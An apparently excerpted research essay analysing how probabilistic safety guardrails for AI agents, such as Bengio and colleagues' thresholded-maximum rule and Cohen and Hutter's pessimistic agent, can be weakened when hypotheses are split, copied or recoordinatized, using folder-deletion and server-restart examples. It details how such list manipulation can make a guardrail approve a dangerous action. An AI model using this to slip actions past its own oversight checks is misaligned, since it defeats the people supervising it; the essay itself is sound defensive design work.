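In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz studied choices for which the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his theorem. It assumes that preferences are consistent, that an option at least as good in every case is at least as good overall, and that it doesn't matter which case brings which outcome. It also assumes that if two options each have the same outcome in two cases, listing those cases separately or together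 doesn't change which option is preferred. Together, these conditions imply that only an option's best and worst cases can affect how it ranks.

If a rule treats hypotheses symmetrically and ignores copies, it can't take into account how many hypotheses imply that an action is dangerous. Suppose one action has a 0.5 probability of harm under the first of two hypotheses and 0.001 under the second, and another action has the reverse. By symmetry they are equally good. Now list the first hypothesis twice. The actions become (0.5, 0.5, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.5), and they must still be equally good because the rule ignores copies. So an action that is dangerous under two of three hypotheses is no worse than one that is dangerous under only one. Any action with the same best and worst case and something in between, such as (0.001, 0.2, 0.5), lies between these two and must be equally good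 as well.

Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule for choosing without probabilities can ignore duplicate entries and also meet four other plausible conditions. One of these is strong dominance, which requires preferring an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better.

The plain maximum violates strong dominance. Suppose deleting the folder has a 0.5 probability of harm under the billing hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, while archiving it has 0.5 and 0.001. The maximum treats the two actions as equal, although archiving is no worse under the first hypothesis and much safer under the second. This matters little for a guardrail that would reject both, but it matters for an agent looking for the safest alternative. Comparing the second-highest probabilities of harm whenever the highest are equal would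 fix this, but the ranking would then depend on how many times each hypothesis is listed. For example, if one action is dangerous under the first hypothesis and safe under the second, and another action is the reverse with the same probabilities, they tie. Listing the first hypothesis twice would make the first action look worse.

Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to the list is a problem for every plausible rule, not just equal weighting. This is right for choices made without probabilities, but it doesn't extend to someone who has grounds for giving danger a weight of one half. She knows that each of the 20 billing dates is much less probable than the benign hypothesis, so the symmetry condition doesn't apply to them, and her average satisfies strong dominance and is unaffected by the split. The theorem is therefore an argument against count-based averages and the plain maximum, but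 not against averaging with weights that someone has reason to believe.

### What splitting does to the guarantee

The guarantee for the ranked rule requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true entry, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. At α = 0.05, this guaranteed a success probability of just under 90% for the folder. Dividing the billing hypothesis into five equal parts gives each part a prior of 0.1. Any of them can serve as the true hypothesis, but the guaranteed probability falls to just under 50%. With ten parts, the guarantee disappears because δ would have to be greater than 1.

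Identical parts gain and lose weight together, so the guarantee depends on the largest part. If one part keeps four fifths of the original weight, its prior is 0.4 and the guarantee is still just under 87.5%, however many parts share the rest.

Under a simplicity prior, rewriting a hypothesis in another language can have the same effect as splitting it. If the true hypothesis takes five more bits in the new language, its unnormalized weight falls to 1/32 of what it was, the same weight each part would have if the hypothesis were split into 32 equal parts. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language.

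The main safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter also contains the prior of a single entry, but there the damage is only on paper. The theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true world-model. The proof uses an altered model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is the prior of this altered model divided by w. As long as the altered model is in the set, causing the event looks worthless to the agent. With w = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.999, the bound is 0.98. If someone divides both models into 20 equal parts, putting a single part's prior into the formula gives only 0.6. But the mass set keeps a member of any group that holds at least 1 − β of the posterior, so the same proof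 works with the total weight of the altered models, and 0.98 still holds.

Cohen and Hutter add that a small w is less of a problem than it seems, because a human mentor could act for the agent at first, and the posterior after that period could serve as a new prior with much more weight on the truth. This is a good reply for a group of equivalent models but not for a single entry, since one of 20 equal copies can never have a posterior above 0.05, however long the mentor continues. Once the group's total posterior is close to 1, further mentoring doesn't help a rule that examines entries one at a time.

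### Merging equivalent hypotheses

The obvious repair is to merge exact copies, which are hypotheses that agree about all possible data and all harms. Because their likelihoods are equal, the merged hypothesis has the sum of their priors and the sum of their posteriors. Merging the ten parts of the billing hypothesis restores its prior to 0.5 and the guarantee to just under 90%. The proof needs no change, since the merged entry is a true hypothesis with a larger prior.

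In the exploding-bandit experiment, if two features always occur together, strings that differ only in which of the two is valuable are equivalent. Merging two such strings doubles the prior to 2/1,024. If one of them is the true string, the highest α that allows a 95% guarantee also doubles, from 0.000049 to 0.000098. With ten arms and random features, two features always occur together in only about 4% of episodes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how copies affect the rules.

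Adding weights together correctly reverses a shared-weight split, but not full-weight copying. Suppose the list contains 21 copies of a benign hypothesis and one dangerous entry. Merging the copies gives the benign hypothesis a posterior of 21/22 and leaves the dangerous one with 1/22, or 0.045, which is below the relative cut-off of 0.048. The copies didn't affect the relative rule while they were listed separately, but merging them makes it drop the dangerous hypothesis. Undoing the copying requires deleting the duplicates and letting the prior rule reassign the weights, which gives each hypothesis one half.

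Removing entries is just as wrong for a shared-weight split. If someone removes 19 of the 20 billing dates as duplicates and rescales the rest, the danger's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.048. The average falls to 0.025, and the guardrail allows the deletion. Anyone who merges hypotheses therefore has to know where the weights came from. Two lists with the same 21 entries in the same proportions need opposite treatment when one came from dividing a considered belief and the other from a generator repeating itself.

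Equivalent entries are also hard to find. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Cohen and colleagues consider restricting the hypotheses to fast programs, which makes their imitator computable but doesn't solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to learn to recognize equivalence, but such a system will sometimes be wrong. If it misses an equivalence, a dangerous hypothesis stays split across several entries. If it mistakes two different hypotheses for equivalent ones, it may merge a dangerous hypothesis into a safe one.

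### Why near-copies resist merging

The 20 billing-date hypotheses predict the same past and the same harm from deletion, but each predicts a different entry in next month's logs, so they are not exact copies. A system that merges only exact equivalents keeps them separate, and the ranked rule still gives 0.001. Any generator of hypotheses can produce such variants by adding a detail that affects some future observation.

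Merging hypotheses that are merely similar requires a tolerance, and two hypotheses that are each within tolerance of a third may not be within tolerance of each other. For example, suppose the possible harm rates of a server restart run from 0.0001 to 0.1, and two rates count as the same if one is at most 50% higher than the other. Nineteen rates, each about 47% above the one before, link the bottom of the range to the top. If the system merges every linked pair, rates that differ by a factor of a thousand become one hypothesis. If it sorts the rates into fixed bands instead, the result depends on where the bands begin and on whether their widths are equal in the rate or in its logarithm, which is the problem of coordinates again.

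Other near-copies agree about all the data but should never be merged. Bengio points out that, without interventions, even unlimited observation can leave several causal models that fit the data. (Statisticians call a set of causal graphs that fit the same observations a Markov equivalence class.) Suppose the folder and the company's billing reports always change on the same day. The billing program may read the folder, or it may write a spare copy of its results there. Both explanations fit any record of dates equally well, but deleting the folder breaks the program only if the program reads it. If the system merged the two explanations and averaged their predictions of harm, the maximum over the merged list would just be that average.

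The altered model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is another such near-copy. It makes the same predictions as the truth until the agent does something unprecedented, and the agent is safe because it treats the two as separate models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that all the models in the mass set eventually agree with the truth about what the agent will observe if it keeps acting as it has. But the models need not agree about actions the agent never takes, which are the ones a guardrail most needs to evaluate.

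To settle which distinctions matter, Gustafsson considers a principle that counts two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He notes that this would probably produce a very large number of states, because almost any distinction affects the outcome of some possible option. Counting only the available options would keep the list short, but then adding an option could change the verdict on the others. If deletion were the only proposal, a guardrail that did this would treat the 20 billing dates as one hypothesis and reject the deletion with an estimate of 0.5. If the agent also asked to take the server offline on each of the 20 dates, every date would become a separate hypothesis, and under the ranked rule the estimate for deletion would fall to 0.001.

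## Can the threshold be made independent of labels and coordinates?

Most of the thresholds considered so far depend on how finely someone divides the list of hypotheses. Suppose again that an agent has restarted a server 100 times without harm, that every harm rate from 0 to 1 is a hypothesis, and that the prior is flat in the rate. If an engineer replaces the continuum with a thousand evenly spaced rates and keeps those with a posterior of at least 0.05, the rates up to about 0.007 remain. With ten thousand rates, none has a posterior much above 0.01, so the same cut-off removes them all. On the full continuum, each exact rate has a posterior of zero, so any positive cut-off removes every rate.

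### Cutting off by density

The usual substitute is a highest-density set. A 95% set adds hypotheses in order of decreasing posterior density until it holds 95% of the posterior, so it is the continuous version of the mass set. After 100 harm-free restarts, the density of the rate θ is 101 × (1 − θ)^100. This density is highest at zero and falls as θ increases, so the set runs from zero to the rate where 1 − (1 − θ)^101 = 0.95, which is 0.029.

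In log-odds, the same posterior density is multiplied by the Jacobian θ(1 − θ), which makes it proportional to θ(1 − θ)^101. This is close to zero for the smallest rates, so the set excludes some of them and must extend to higher rates to contain 95% of the posterior probability. If the engineer measures restarts per harmful event, 1/θ, the Jacobian is θ² and the effect is stronger.

| Coordinate | 95% highest-density set, converted to harm rates |
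|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0 to 0.029 |
| Log-odds of harm | 0.0004 to 0.046 |
| Restarts per harmful event | 0.0005 to 0.101 |

The posterior and the average risk of 0.0098 are the same in all three rows. But a guardrail that compares the highest rate in the set with a harm limit of 0.05 allows the restart in the first two coordinates and rejects it in the third.

Druilhet and Marin (2007) give an even simpler case in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*. The prior on the rate is flat, and the one observed use causes harm. The posterior density then peaks at a rate of 1 if we use the rate as the coordinate, at 2/3 if we use log-odds, and at 1/3 if we use odds. With odds, the "most probable" rate is below one half even though the only observed use caused harm.

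Evans and Shakhatreh show in *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences* (2008) that, under mild conditions, every interval containing 95% of the posterior is a highest-density set in some coordinate. For the server, the upper end of the set could be anywhere from just above 0.029 to just below 1. They concede that the coordinate they construct depends on the data, but they see no clear general way to rule out such coordinates.

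Druilhet and Marin divide the posterior density by the density of Jeffreys' prior before applying the cut-off. A change of coordinate multiplies both densities by the same Jacobian, so the quotient stays the same at every point. Jeffreys' prior serves only as the scale for measuring density, and the posterior can come from any prior. For the server, the quotient is proportional to √θ × (1 − θ)^100.5, and the 95% set runs from about 0.00006 to 0.0305 in every coordinate.

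The repair also brings in the weaknesses of Jeffreys' prior. If the tester had planned to continue until the first harmful restart, the Fisher information would be different, which would move the top of the set from 0.0305 to about 0.046 with the same prior and the same 100 harmless restarts. Druilhet and Marin offer more than one way to remove unknowns that are of no direct interest, and these can give different units of length. They also note that the Jeffreys measure doesn't exist in many important problems that violate the usual regularity conditions.

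### Comparing each hypothesis with its own prior

A different unit is available in every problem that has a proper prior, namely the prior itself. The posterior-to-prior ratio is the posterior weight of a hypothesis divided by its own prior weight. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | D) ÷ P(h) = P(D | h) ÷ Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′)

so the ratio is also the likelihood of the hypothesis divided by the average likelihood over the whole list. A ratio of 1 means that h predicted the data as well as the list did on average.

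The safety guarantee for the thresholded maximum already contains this ratio, because Bengio and colleagues derive it from a lower limit of δ on the ratio of the true hypothesis. Only their single threshold α made it necessary to guess that hypothesis's prior. We can skip the guess by giving each hypothesis its own cut-off and keeping h whenever

P(h | D) ≥ δ × P(h)

Whichever hypothesis on the list is true, this set contains it at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set is then at least the true probability, and this bound doesn't require an estimate of P(h\*).

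Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, state the result in this form for densities as well as lists, so it also covers the continuum that the fixed threshold could not handle. They apply it to drawing balls from an urn. In one simulation, 61 draws from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that green was in the majority. An experimenter can check after every draw and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. They call the prior a "working" prior because it need not express anyone's beliefs. A very inaccurate prior gives a wider set than an accurate one, but the coverage holds for both.

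A shared-weight split has no effect on this set. The parts have the same likelihood as the original and contribute the same total to the average likelihood, so each part has the same ratio as the original. The ranked rule excluded all 20 billing dates because each had a posterior of only 0.025. But each also has a prior of 0.025, so its ratio is 1, well above the threshold, and the estimated risk stays at 0.5 whether there are 20 dates or 20,000.

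Changing coordinates doesn't affect the ratio of posterior to prior density, for the same reason as in Druilhet and Marin's repair: the Jacobian multiplies both densities, so it cancels. Declaring the prior flat in the new coordinates does change the set, but only because it changes the average likelihood. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) notes that the family of sets built from this ratio doesn't depend on the prior of the quantity being inferred. The likelihoods alone determine the order in which hypotheses enter the set, and the prior determines only the likelihood cutoff.

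The table shows how much this matters after 100 harm-free restarts, with δ = 0.05. The log-odds priors exclude rates within either one in a million or one in a trillion of 0 or 1.

| Prior | Average risk | Average likelihood | Highest rate in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the rate | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 0.073 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.0050 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Flat in log-odds, one in a million | 0.0012 | 0.31 | 0.041 |
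| Flat in log-odds, one in a trillion | 0.00045 | 0.41 | 0.038 |

The average risk varies by a factor of 22, while the highest rate in the set varies by a factor of less than 2. The average likelihood can't exceed the highest likelihood, which is 1 here, so under every prior the set includes all rates with (1 − θ)^100 ≥ 0.05, which means rates up to 0.0295.

There is no corresponding ceiling. Under a prior with density 10θ^9, the expected rate of harm is ten in every eleven restarts. After 100 harmless restarts, the average likelihood under this prior is extremely low, so the set reaches a rate of 0.29. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2022) finds that as a bell-shaped prior becomes wider, the set eventually covers the whole line, whatever the data. A guardrail with such a bad prior would be overcautious, which is the better way to err.

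Even with a sensible prior, the set is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. Pawel and colleagues use a trial of dexamethasone in hospitalized Covid-19 patients, which estimated the drug's effect on mortality as −0.19 on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.07. The set with δ = 1/10 runs from −0.37 to 0. It guarantees only 90% coverage, but does so under any stopping rule.

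### What added-weight copies can still do

Copies with their own full weight do change the average likelihood, so they can move the line. Take k benign entries and one dangerous one with equal priors and, as before, a likelihood ratio of λ. The posterior-to-prior ratio for the dangerous entry is

λ × (k + 1) ÷ (λ + k)

For the folder, λ is 1, and the ratio is 1 for every k. Even with a million benign copies, the dangerous hypothesis stays in the set and the estimate stays at 0.5.

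If the evidence counts against the danger, the ratio falls from 2λ ÷ (1 + λ) with one benign entry towards λ as benign entries are added. This is a fall of less than a factor of two, so copies can remove the danger only if its ratio was already below 2δ. With δ at 0.05, λ must be between about 0.026 and 0.05. At λ = 0.04, the ratio is 0.077 with one benign entry and 0.0495 with four, so the fourth removes the danger. The factor could be larger if the danger had started with most of the prior weight. The odds of danger, by contrast, are divided by the number of benign entries, k, so copies can lower them without limit.

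The guarantee still holds when hypotheses are copied, because it only limits how often the data will exclude a real danger, to at most 5% of the time. Copying changes which histories lead to that error.

But the copies have to be on the list before the data arrive, because the coverage bound holds only for priors that don't depend on the data, as Pawel and colleagues stress. Suppose a fair coin has just been flipped five times, and someone now adds the hypothesis that it had to produce exactly that sequence, with a prior of 0.99. The average likelihood is then about 0.99. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the sequence a probability of 1/32, so its ratio is 0.032 and it is excluded from the set. This would happen after any five flips, so the true hypothesis would be excluded every time. An automated system that keeps generating explanations for its own logs could easily do this by accident.

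### Why not cut at one?

The statistician Michael Evans has developed a theory of inference around the same quantity, which he calls the relative belief ratio. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, base this theory on a principle of evidence, under which data support a hypothesis if they raise its probability and count against it if they lower it. The natural cut-off is therefore 1, and the hypotheses with ratios above 1 form what they call the plausible region. After the 100 restarts, with a flat prior on the rate, that region ends at a rate of 0.045 and holds 99% of the posterior.

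It behaves quite differently on a short list of hypotheses. The silent logs don't change the probability of either hypothesis about the folder, so neither has a ratio above 1 and the plausible region is empty. If the logs had made the billing hypothesis very slightly less probable, the region would contain only the benign one and the guardrail would report 0.001. Evans and Zheng give an example with three equally weighted hypotheses in which one observation leaves a single hypothesis in the region, with a posterior of 5/12, so the truth is more likely to be outside the region than in it.

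They would reply that the region was meant to be used only with its posterior probability, which they report as the strength of belief in it. They would add that experimenters should plan enough data to keep the chance of missing the truth small. That is reasonable for a physicist estimating a signal, but a guardrail has to decide about this deletion with the logs it has. It needs all the hypotheses that are still possible, including ones whose probability has fallen somewhat, and a small δ suits that purpose much better than 1.

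### The price of ignoring the prior

So the threshold can be made independent of exact splits and of coordinates, and nearly independent of copies. Unfortunately, what makes it independent also removes the main reason for dismissing far-fetched hypotheses.

One false hypothesis described earlier matches the truth except that it predicts a disaster from the next new action. It has the same likelihood as the truth, so it has the same ratio and stays in the set whenever the truth does, whatever its prior. If the truth had a prior of 0.5, the ranked rule with α at 0.02 would drop a rival whose prior was a billionth of that. The ratio set would keep that rival, even if its prior were 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the list contains such a rival for every action, the maximum over the set is 1 for every action and the guardrail rejects them all.

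Refinement leads to the same place by smaller steps. In the earlier example of the folder that might hold the only copy of a contract, the estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and then to 1 as the hypotheses become more detailed, and there it stays. (*Measuring Statistical Evidence*, from 2024, states the general relation, that the ratio of a broad hypothesis is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their prior shares. Here the parts all predict the same logs, so they all have the ratio of the whole.)

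A better method for constructing the set would not help. Suppose a method guarantees that the set will contain each hypothesis on the list with probability at least 95% if that hypothesis is true. Because the truth and its disastrous twin give the same probabilities to all the data so far, the set must also include the twin at least 95% of the time when the twin is false. The method can exclude the twin more often only if the guarantee is weaker for hypotheses with low priors. For instance, the guarantee could hold only on average over the prior, as it does for a 95% posterior set. The set then depends again on the prior weights, and therefore on the rule that produced them.

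One could apply the ratio to kinds of hypotheses instead. Suppose a thousand hypotheses share a small prior weight equally, and each predicts disaster at a different one of the next thousand actions but otherwise agrees with the truth. After 951 harmless actions, 49 of them remain. Each still has a ratio of about 1, but the ratio of the whole group is about 0.049, so a guardrail with δ at 0.05 can drop the whole group. A sensible person would reason in roughly this way, but the guardrail would miss a disaster at one of the last 49 actions. The guarantee now holds only on average over the group, not for each member.

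The result also depends on how we group the hypotheses. If we group them by what they predict for the next action, the one that predicts disaster is alone in its group and survives. Someone has to decide that it belongs with the 951 that failed, which is the same problem as merging near-copies.

The ratio set is useful where it rejects little, as with a few substantively different mechanisms that are written down before the data are seen and each leave the details to chance. There it prevents a dangerous hypothesis from being split into pieces that fall below a threshold. It also helps with sensor tampering, because while the sensor works, the hypotheses about actual and recorded harm both stay in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever their priors. For an open-ended class of computer programs, the guarantee seems to me irrelevant to a working guardrail, because it holds by rejecting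 almost everything.

### Sets based on likelihood alone

A designer could drop the prior and keep each hypothesis whose likelihood is at least a fraction c of the highest likelihood on the list. Copies of any kind, splits and changes of coordinates then have no effect, because they change neither the likelihood of any hypothesis nor the highest likelihood. For the server, with c = 0.05, the set ends at 0.0295, the floor that every prior shared.

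Machine-learning researchers have recently taken up this idea. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) describes a way to train such sets of plausible models and report the range of their predictions. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) focuses on large models, where retraining many copies or running a full Bayesian analysis often takes too much computation. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses the resulting lower and upper probabilities to make cautious decisions.

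A threshold on relative likelihood loses the guarantee that the set contains the true hypothesis. In an example from the 2025 paper, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a set with c at 0.9 excludes it. A lower c would fix that case, but it can still fail with a richer list of hypotheses. Suppose the list contains the fair coin and, for every possible sequence of flips, a hypothesis that predicts exactly that sequence. One of these always has a likelihood of 1. After five flips the fair coin's relative likelihood is 1/32, or 0.031, so a set with c at 0.05 excludes it whatever the flips were.

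The highest likelihood behaves here like the average likelihood under a prior that puts all its weight on the best-fitting hypothesis, chosen after seeing the result. Pawel and colleagues agree with earlier critics that treating this as a prior amounts to "cheating". The average likelihood in the ratio set avoids this problem because its weights are set beforehand and the many sequences have to share them.

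*Universal Inference* (2019) restores a guarantee by splitting the data. One part is used to select the best-fitting hypothesis, and the other to compare every hypothesis with it. If each part gets 50 of the harmless restarts, the 95% set extends to a rate of 0.058, about twice as high as before. The basic method requires the two parts to be independent, which they may not be when the data are the history of an agent that reacts to what it sees. The method also doesn't help exclude the disastrous twin, which fits both parts as well as the truth does.

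Evans and Zheng also object that nothing in the likelihood determines c, and that the same relative likelihood may not mean the same strength of evidence in two different problems. The first objection applies to δ as well, but δ can be interpreted as the permitted chance of excluding the true hypothesis.

### Quantiles and tail averages

A guardrail could use the posterior distribution over the predicted probability of harm, without deciding which hypotheses are plausible. The 95% posterior quantile is the lowest probability of harm that at most 5% of the posterior weight exceeds. The tail average is the mean probability of harm within the worst 5% of the posterior weight. In finance these are called value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies both to uncertainty about which model of the world is correct.

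Both use only the total posterior weight at each level of harm, so exact splits and changes of coordinate can't affect them. Like the average, they still depend on the prior. For the four priors in the table above, the 95% quantile of the server's harm rate is 0.029, 0.019, 0.0063 and 0.0023. It falls by a factor of 13, nearly as much as the average does.

Full-weight benign copies lower both as well, but in different ways. For the folder:

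| Benign entries | Average | 95% quantile | Tail average, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2505 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0464 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 39 | 0.0135 | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| 99 | 0.0060 | 0.001 | 0.1008 |
| 203 | 0.0034 | 0.001 | 0.0499 |

The quantile drops from 0.5 to 0.001 at the nineteenth benign entry, when the weight on the dangerous hypothesis no longer exceeds 5%. Below that weight, the quantile does not depend on how severe the danger is. If the hypothesis has a posterior of 0.04, the quantile is 0.001 whether it predicts harm with probability 0.5 or with certainty, but the tail average is 0.40 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the general point that a quantile limits how often failures occur but gives no information about how severe they are.

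The same lecture notes give an equivalent definition of the tail average. If the tail has size ε, the tail average is the highest average obtainable by reweighting the hypotheses, as long as no hypothesis gets more than 1/ε times its posterior. Here ε is 0.05, so the tail average is the worst case when the listed weights could be too low by a factor of up to 20.

This addresses copying directly. Suppose a careful person would give the danger a posterior of 0.5, while a count-based rule with 39 benign entries gives it 1/40. The listed weight is then too low by a factor of 20, and the tail average is exactly 0.2505, the average the careful person would have reported. With fewer copies, the tail average is higher. A designer who can bound how badly the list might distort the weights can therefore choose ε to cover that distortion, without finding or merging any copies.

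Refinement can still change the tail average, but the tail average always stays between the ordinary average and 1/ε times that average. When the contract case becomes a separate hypothesis, the tail average rises from 0.001 to 0.02. Dividing that case further leaves it at 0.02, whereas the maximum over the ratio set went to 1. The quantile falls to zero. If every hypothesis is refined until it predicts harm with probability 0 or 1, the tail average equals the ordinary average divided by ε, capped at 1. A harm limit of 0.05 on the tail average then has the same effect as a limit of 0.0025 on the ordinary average.

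It is also easier to compute than a maximum over rare hypotheses. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which in the present notation is

tail average = min over τ of [τ + E(max(harm − τ, 0)) ÷ ε]

where E is the posterior average and τ is a trial level of harm. With 99 benign entries the best τ is 0.001, and the formula gives 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.499 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1008, as in the table. Samples from the posterior are enough to estimate it, provided that some of them fall in the tail.

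The formula cannot be computed from a single averaged probability, so a Predictor that reports only the average would not be enough, because the average hides how the hypotheses' predictions differ. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues has a slower mode that proposes several latent explanations and averages the predictions over them. The individual predictions would presumably be available in that mode, though the design's guardrail does not use them in this way.

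Choosing ε is difficult. It would have to be about 0.002 to cover the 1,024 benign copies that ten irrelevant yes-or-no details produce. If the hypotheses were then fully refined, a harm limit of 0.05 would reject every action with an average risk above roughly 0.0001, including deleting an unused folder.

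## Can a better choice of prior or weights remove the dependence?

The tail average allows for badly chosen weights but doesn't correct them. With correct weights, the ordinary average would be enough. The most direct attempt to correct them is the dilution prior, which the statistician Edward George proposed in 1999. It gives a cluster of similar models a fixed total weight and divides that total among the members, so a new member takes weight only from its own cluster.

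### Sharing weight within a cluster

The simplest case is the regression with k cloned variables, where equal weight per model gave odds of 2^k − 1 to 1 in the clones' favour. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* corrects this by lowering each clone's own prior probability of inclusion. If an ordinary variable has probability θ₁, each clone gets

θ₂ = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^(1/k)

The chance of leaving out every clone is then (1 − θ₂)^k = 1 − θ₁, the same as for one ordinary variable. With θ₁ at one half and ten clones, θ₂ is about 0.067, and the odds of including at least one clone fall from 1,023:1 to even.

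This corrects the average, but it makes any rule that evaluates the clones one at a time work less well. The median probability model keeps each variable whose posterior inclusion probability is at least one half. Even if it is certain from the data that at least one clone belongs in the model, each clone's posterior inclusion probability is only 0.067 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.13, so the rule drops them all. A fixed cut-off drops the 20 billing dates for the same reason.

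The beta-binomial prior, a common default, reduces the dependence without anyone having to identify the clones. In its simplest form, it gives equal weight to every possible number of included variables, then divides that weight equally among the models of each size. Suppose a model contains one of ten distinct variables. The prior odds of adding at least one clone are 0.2 if there is one clone and 2.8 if there are ten. The odds rise by a factor of 14, compared with 1,023 when every model has equal weight.

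Real variables are rarely exact copies of each other, and the paper calls its advice for other patterns of correlation "far less clear". George sketches three formulas that measure redundancy directly.

One way to set the prior is to generate random imaginary data, find the model of a given size that fits best, and repeat. A model's prior probability is the share of rounds in which it fits best, so near-identical models split those rounds between them. Calculating this prior exactly requires comparing every model, and 30 variables give more than a billion models.

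A formula that needs less computation multiplies each model's weight by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its variables, which is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if one is redundant. Every model with two or more exact clones then gets zero weight, but if there are k clones, the k models that contain only one of them keep their full weight. The odds for the cloned variable are therefore k to 1, so they still grow in proportion to the number of clones. George acknowledges that the formula does not account for similar models that use different variables.

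The remaining formula works for any kind of model. It weights each model by the sum of its distances from the others. Three equidistant models get one third each. If the third instead coincides with the second, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as desired.

For a list with one dangerous hypothesis and k copies of one benign hypothesis, the distance formula works perfectly. If the two kinds are at distance 1, the dangerous entry has a sum of k and each of the k copies has a sum of 1, so danger keeps half of the weight for every k. But suppose there are two distinct benign hypotheses, also at distance 1 from each other, with k copies of each. The dangerous entry's sum is 2k, while each of the 2k benign entries has a sum of k + 1. The danger's share is

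2k ÷ (2k + 2k × (k + 1)) = 1 ÷ (k + 2)

With nine copies of each benign hypothesis, this is 1/11. The folder's average is then 0.046, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

### Who decides what is similar?

The distance formula also needs a definition of distance. George suggests, among other options, comparing the probabilities that two models give to the data. This would be a serious mistake for the folder, because the dangerous hypothesis and the benign one both predict a month of silent logs with certainty, so the distance between them is zero. If we add a third hypothesis, under which some program opens the folder every day, it gets half of the weight, and the dangerous hypothesis shares the other half equally with the k benign copies. Once the silent logs rule out the third hypothesis, the dangerous hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1/(k + 1), the same as under a count-based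 prior.

A useful distance would therefore have to include differences in predicted harm, and a designer would have to decide how much they count relative to differences in predicted data. In practice, researchers often form the clusters by judgment. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Durlauf and colleagues used dilution priors in 2008 to spread weight evenly over economic theories, which requires deciding what counts as one theory.

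The same survey describes Moser and Hofmarcher's comparison of a uniform prior, George's random-data prior and a prior designed for interactions between variables. On the same data, all three gave about equally accurate predictions but very different results for which variables belonged in the model, so a designer could not have used predictive accuracy to decide which prior to trust.

Some priors dilute weight automatically because they build each hypothesis in steps. George describes one for decision trees that first picks a variable at random and then picks a split point for it. A variable with many possible split points therefore gets no more weight than one with few.

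A guardrail could do the same by asking whether any program uses the folder before asking which one. The danger would then get half the weight, however many programs the system could name. But another designer might first ask which of three programs, if any, uses the folder, and give the danger three quarters. A third designer might list "still in use" alongside three other reasons for the silence and give the danger one quarter. Ma (2018) proves in *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* that a procedure of this kind, which adds one variable at a time, can produce any prior over regression models. Building hypotheses in steps therefore makes the designer's choices easier to see but doesn't limit them.

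This still improves on counting, because a person can discuss whether "in use" and "not in use" deserve equal weight but could hardly discuss the weight of each of a thousand generated entries. But George warns that dilution is unsuitable for comparing two individual models, because their relative strength shouldn't depend on whether a third is on the list.

### Choosing weights by predictive success

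Stacking does without a prior over models. It chooses weights by how well the weighted combination predicts data that the models have not seen. For each observation y_i, an analyst fits every model to the remaining data and records the probability p_k(y_i) that model k gives to y_i. The weights w_k are the non-negative numbers, summing to one, that maximize

(1/n) × Σ log(Σ w_k × p_k(y_i))

The outer sum runs over the n observations and the inner one over the models.

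If model 2 duplicates model 1, the inner sum contains (w₁ + w₂) × p₁(y_i), so only the total of the two weights affects the score. The duplicate adds no new combination, so the best forecast stays the same. Yao describes this immunity as unique to stacking and notes that Bayesian averaging often performs disastrously when the list contains many similar weak models.

Yao explains that, under certain conditions, a model's stacking weight approximates the share of cases in which that model predicts best. The weight is not the probability that the model is true, and a model that is poor overall can still receive weight as long as the data include the cases it predicts well.

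The data contain no examples of a harm that has never occurred. Both hypotheses about the folder assign probability 1 to every silent log entry, so every choice of weights gets the same score. The guardrail would therefore report a risk anywhere between 0.001 and 0.5, depending on where the optimization started.

Stacking does worse with server restarts. Suppose one hypothesis puts the harm rate at 0.0001 and another puts it at 0.01. After a single harmless restart, stacking gives all the weight to the lower rate, because any weight on the higher one would lower the score. It therefore estimates the risk at 0.0001, while a Bayesian average that began with equal weights would still give about 0.005. If one restart in a hundred then causes harm, stacking moves all the weight to the higher rate. For hypotheses like these, stacking matches the observed frequency of harm as closely as the listed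 rates allow.

Stacking would be more useful if the company had records of thousands of past deletions, including some that broke a program, because it could then give weight to general hypotheses about deletions if they predicted the failures. Yao also describes a version in which the weights vary with the circumstances, so a model could get more weight for old folders than for new ones. Neither the records nor the varying weights would help with a kind of harm that has not happened before.

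### Weighting programs by length

As an example of a neutral prior, Bengio and colleagues weight each program of L bits by 2^−L. This is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no complete program in the language is the beginning of another, any sequence of tosses spells out at most one complete program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

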